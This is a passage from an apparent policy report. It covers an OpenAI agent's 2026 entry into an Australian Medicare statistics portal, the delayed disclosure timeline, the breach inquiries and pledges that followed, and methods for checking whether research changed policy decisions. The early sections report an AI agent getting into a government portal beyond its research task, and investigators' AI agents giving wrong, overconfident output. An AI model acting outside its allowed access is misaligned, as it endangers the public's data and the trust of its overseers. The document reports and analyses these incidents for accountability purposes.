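The limits on the outside investigation probably did more harm than the wait. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, Fortune reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had missed warning signs weeks earlier. So the independent evidence does not cover the weeks when the attack would have been easiest to prevent. The investigators initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so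 much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

The UN panel's September brief relied partly on these reports. OpenAI's two reports and its talk had concentrated on one incident, but California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

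### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. The dates below are Australian, so the access is dated 19 June, though it was still 18 June in the United States. Most of them come from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents the messages as a timeline.

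| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Days since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gets into a Medicare statistics portal, and nobody notices | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 1 |
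| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real | 4 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 4 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 17 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review | 35 |

For the first 54 days, anyone who found the same flaw could have used it, and the agency had no reason to look. OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face breach had led it to search old records. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice for Australian organisations about Hugging Face. Neither the directorate nor OpenAI knew at the time that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government website 35 days earlier.

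The following 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew and Australia did not. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted more facts before speaking to the organisations affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in early September, about a week before the company's email. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the portal by then, but somebody in his company had known for weeks.

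Australia then took nine days to pass the message up its own hierarchy. The email sat unopened for about 36 hours, and a weekend followed. The cybersecurity team tested the flaw before telling officials outside the agency, much as OpenAI had investigated before telling Australia. Each organisation had a reasonable case for waiting until it was sure. OpenAI could easily have emailed the national cyber security centre as well.

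Nobody has reported that anyone else used the flaw, and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The danger was that someone else could exploit the flaw while it remained open. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, 29 days was far too long. The delay also damaged trust in OpenAI, and officials spent part of September worrying that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

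A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days, the EU code's five-day deadline by 24, and California's 15-day deadline by 14. None would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, since each deadline runs from when the company knows. The report would also have gone to authorities in New York, Brussels or Sacramento, none of which has a duty to tell the Australian government.

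Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. This makes Australia's law difficult to write, because heavy penalties for breaches also punish the companies that admit to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that it was up to them whether to tell anyone.

### What became of the inquiries and the pledges

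Australia's government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with mandatory reporting and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review recommended fixed time limits for reports, but the government had not yet said how long companies would have. Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties, which is a sensible answer to the problem Kwon's admission raised. The review also proposed an offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI model. OpenAI is unlikely to be punished, because the agent broke no existing Australian law and nobody had formally reported a crime to the police. Other countries may not be told as much. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, but the Australian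 documents became public only because a senator asked for them.

The American inquiries have moved more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of several AI companies and expects to compel testimony and documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This could be the most informative of all these channels, although most of what the agency obtains will stay confidential unless it brings a case. The investigation was still under way at the end of October. California's suit, which had only just begun in November, may bring internal records into open court. The state may have another claim on OpenAI through the commitments the Attorneys General secured when the company restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments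 cover decisions such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model.

The White House accord of 29 September has no enforcement mechanism. Its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI), agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. On 3 December they met administration officials and accepted the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance, also by 31 January.

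None of the four layers sends anything to the government. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, which decides what to fix. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord, but Mowshowitz points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. If an auditor did check this and had to send its findings to a regulator, officials would get information that no American company has yet promised them.

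## Checking whether research changed a decision

A regulator can receive an auditor's findings without acting on them, or have unrelated reasons for doing exactly what a researcher recommended. Governments and funders increasingly expect researchers to show that their work had an effect, so the people who check usually need to find one.

### Five stages

Suppose the researcher who tested a chatbot in English and Portuguese wants to know what the health regulator did with her finding. She can look for it at five stages.

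| Stage | What she can observe | What this does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The unit chief opened the email or came to the briefing | That anyone took the finding in |
| Understood | An official can restate the finding and its limits | That it will count when the agency decides |
| Cited | The guidance refers to her study | That the text would have been different without it |
| Adopted | The guidance asks for tests in every language | That her study was the reason |
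| Carried out | Companies run the tests and fix the faults | That patients get less harmful advice, or that she deserves the credit |

Patients care most about the last stage, but it is the hardest to trace back to the researcher, because by then a news story, an election or another country's rules could explain it equally well. One stage can also happen without another. An agency may adopt a measure without citing anyone, and a finding that changes how officials think about a problem may leave no document behind. Adoption may also not lead to action, as happened with New York City's rule on bias audits.

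Before-and-after comparisons are especially unreliable for AI because interest in it rose everywhere at once. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. It tripled in 2024 alone, from 9.8 to 30.4 percent, in the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT. A group that had briefed company boards in 2023 would have seen a large change the next year, but almost all of it would have happened anyway. Mentioning AI risk in an annual report also doesn't show that a company tests its systems any differently.

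### Tracing citations with Overton

Citation is the easiest stage to count. The usual tool is Overton, an index of policy documents that launched in 2019. In June 2025 it held about 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*). Overton's software looks in each document for text that resembles a reference, extracts details such as the title and year, and searches for a match in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, which are permanent identifiers for publications. A researcher can then look up her paper and see which documents cite it.

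Overton found a scholarly reference in only 7.7 percent of the documents. The figure was 31 percent for think tanks and 4.7 percent for governments, which publish most of the documents in the index. Government documents may cite less research, but part of the gap could come from limits in how the software detects references. Overton handles Western reference styles best and is likely to miss works without a DOI. English-language documents supply 83 percent of the scholarly references it finds, and the index has few documents from before 2009. Overton also cannot detect when an official relies on a study without citing it.

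Overton may miss the evidence that bears most directly on a decision about a particular AI model, because system cards and evaluators' reports often appear only as web pages without DOIs. Its count can also overstate a researcher's influence on government. Overton treats think tanks as policy sources, so a paper can collect "policy citations" without any official having seen it. One document in the index has 14,633 scholarly references, so a citation in it is very weak evidence of influence. A researcher should therefore count government documents separately and read the passage around each citation. A count of zero is normal. Murat and colleagues mention an earlier study, using a different tracker, that found policy citations for only 1.12 percent of some 12 million papers published between 2012 and 2018.

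Tran and colleagues report a finding by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne (2025) that the citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. This figure may describe academic papers rather than government documents. In an earlier version of the research, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), Suh, Bang and Han searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers matching "AI" and "policy", then calculated the share that cited at least one preprint from arXiv, the repository where most AI papers first appear.

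If Suh and Byrne kept that method, their 40 percent means that four in ten papers by academics who write about AI policy cited at least one preprint. That is a much weaker claim than that 40 percent of the research they cited was preprints. Tran and colleagues thought the 40 percent nearly identical to the share of preprints they had found in American dockets, but the match is probably a coincidence, since their figure counts citations and Suh and Byrne's counts papers. Because of the rise, someone tracing a paper should search for the preprint as well as the published version, which may have a different title.

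### Why a citation is not use

A citation can be weak evidence that research changed a decision. In the 854 American federal rules that Love analysed, about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. This is partly because agencies have a legal duty to respond to comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that the Supreme Court first described this as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act about a decade ago.

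The other third does not prove influence, because the agency may have changed the text for another reason. To learn how much a citation shows about influence, one would have to compare how often the text changed after comments the agency cited with how often it changed after comments the agency ignored.

Some researchers still use citation to measure how responsive an agency is. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, between 2010 and 2022, and checked which of them the agency cited in its final rules. Kinnard concluded that the agency responded more to high-quality comments than to powerful members. If Love is right, the result may show only which comments the agency felt obliged to answer.

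The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at American rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and much less often when it asked for a different policy. A researcher whose comment led an agency to clarify a definition has had an effect, but she should not report it as a policy change.

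How often policy documents cite research also depends on which party holds power. Furnas, LaPira and Wang's *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* used Overton to study documents from congressional committees and from 121 American think tanks with a clear political leaning. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it made 196 more citations on average in the following two-year term. A research group's citations could therefore jump after an election even if the group had done nothing new.

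The two parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers in the study were cited by both. Some of this gap is unrelated to party, because a paper with a single citation cannot be cited by both, and the study's numbers imply that roughly three in four papers had only one. Furnas and colleagues estimated that the overlap would be 12 to 13 percent if party made no difference. Among papers with two or more citations, both parties cited 31 percent of those in Congress, compared with an expected 59 percent, and 21 percent of those in the think tanks, compared with an expected 51 percent.

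Different priorities explain part of the gap, but it persists when the documents cover the same subject. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each wrote about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, and only one of those appeared in both documents. The left-leaning think tank mostly cited work on who gains and loses from a higher minimum wage, while the right-leaning one cited work on employment.

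The two sides may be asking different questions, so the gap does not show that either cites research in bad faith. But neither document described the evidence fully.

A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, examined papers cited by both parties. These made up 6.7 percent of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics United in Science*. The preprint, *Bipartisan-Cited Science*, found that they were concentrated in monetary policy and healthcare, and notably absent from climate and inequality. Anyone who wants an AI law to survive a change of majority should check which party's documents cite the supporting research, as well as how many documents cite it.

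### How many offices a fair test needs

A better test would ignore citations and compare what briefed offices do with what other offices do. Suppose 30 percent of state agencies will adopt a rule on testing chatbots anyway, and a briefing raises this to 40 percent, about the size of the effect that Hjort and colleagues found among Brazilian mayors. The number of offices needed in each group is roughly

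n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two adoption rates. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. With rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 offices in each group.

A group that compares 100 offices it briefed with 100 similar ones has only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect. Using thousands of comparison offices would raise the chance only to just under 60 percent, because only 100 offices would have been briefed. With 100 offices on each side, the group could reliably detect a rise from 30 percent only if it reached about 49 percent, and few briefings are likely to have that large an effect.

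The result would mislead either way. If adoption looked the same in both groups, the briefings might still have worked. A statistically significant difference would have to be at least 13 points, which would overestimate a true effect of 10 points.

All this assumes that briefings are assigned to offices at random. If offices get a briefing by accepting an invitation, even a very large sample will not separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the interest that led them to accept. When a single parliament passes a single law, there is nothing to compare it with.

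### Checks that a small group can afford

Briefings probably change what people know more than what their offices do, so a test of understanding needs fewer offices. If half of briefed staff members but only one in five unbriefed ones could say that the chatbot's safeguards fail about five times as often in Portuguese, the same formula gives about 36 offices in each group. A group planning 100 briefings could draw 50 offices at random to brief now and leave the rest for three months. Before the second round, someone who does not know which offices have been briefed could phone all 100 and ask them to restate the finding. Even a good result would be little evidence of adoption, as the trials in American cities showed.

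Comparing a draft rule with the final version is a more direct way to check for influence on a decision. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a study of how American agencies deal with the unfair distribution of environmental harm, explains that comments may have mattered if they raised a concern that was missing from the draft and addressed in the final rule. For a companion chapter, *Policy Influence*, people read a random sample of rules and recorded whether each coalition of commenters got the outcome it wanted, so the measure does not depend on whom the agency thanked.

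Comparing a researcher's request with the final rule is more convincing when the request was unusual. If 200 commenters asked for tests in more languages, a researcher who was one of them cannot claim credit for the change. She has a much better case if only she suggested a cut-off of 500,000 speakers and the final rule contains it.

Even so, many comparisons will find nothing. Tran and colleagues note that computer analyses of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. One possible reason is that the outcome is already settled when the comment period opens. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a long dispute over whether the period is mostly "window-dressing". If it is, research has its effect before the first public draft, too early for this method to detect. Some rules have no public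 draft at all. In *Access Denied*, a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Minovi (2025) counted about 600 final rules from six American science agencies in the first half-year of the second Trump administration, 182 of which had skipped notice and comment.

Process tracing can be used to study those earlier stages. The researcher reconstructs how one decision was made from emails, meeting notes and interviews, and at each step asks what she would expect to find if her work had mattered and if it had not. For example, her memo must have arrived before the options were settled. If it arrived later, she can drop the claim that it mattered, but arriving in time proves little. Stronger evidence is rare, such as an internal email showing that someone pasted her table into the options paper.

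Bayes' rule shows why the two kinds of evidence differ. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her memo mattered, and that such an email would turn up 30 percent of the time if the memo mattered and 2 percent of the time if it did not. Finding the email raises her estimate to about 79 percent, while failing to find it lowers the estimate only to about 15 percent.

Freedom-of-information requests can produce such documents, though they take time and officials can withhold material. Interviews are quicker but less reliable, because officials are polite to people who have helped them and may not remember where an idea came from. Asking someone who opposed the measure helps, as does looking for the same idea in earlier texts. For example, parts of California's SB 53 were older than its expert report.

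The easiest check has to start before the decision, when the group writes down what it expects the agency to do, by when, and how likely this would be without the group's help. It gives the note to someone outside the group, because otherwise it will be tempted to claim credit for any change that happens. Public consultations are convenient for practising this, since the government publishes the question and usually its answer. Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues (2026), in *Overton Engage*, describe a free database of such opportunities, including 5,059 from the UK, though they stress that it does not measure influence.

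Predictions become more useful when the group makes many of them and an outsider supplies the baseline. Suppose a forecaster who does not know the group's plans gives each of 20 agencies a 30 percent chance of requiring language tests within a year. The group then briefs all 20. About six should require the tests even without a briefing, and if the forecasts are right and the agencies decide independently, the chance of 11 or more doing so is less than 2 percent. Agencies often react to the same news, however, so a single chatbot scandal could lead all 20 to require tests. The group should therefore also ask the forecaster how likely such a scandal is and how many agencies would act after one.
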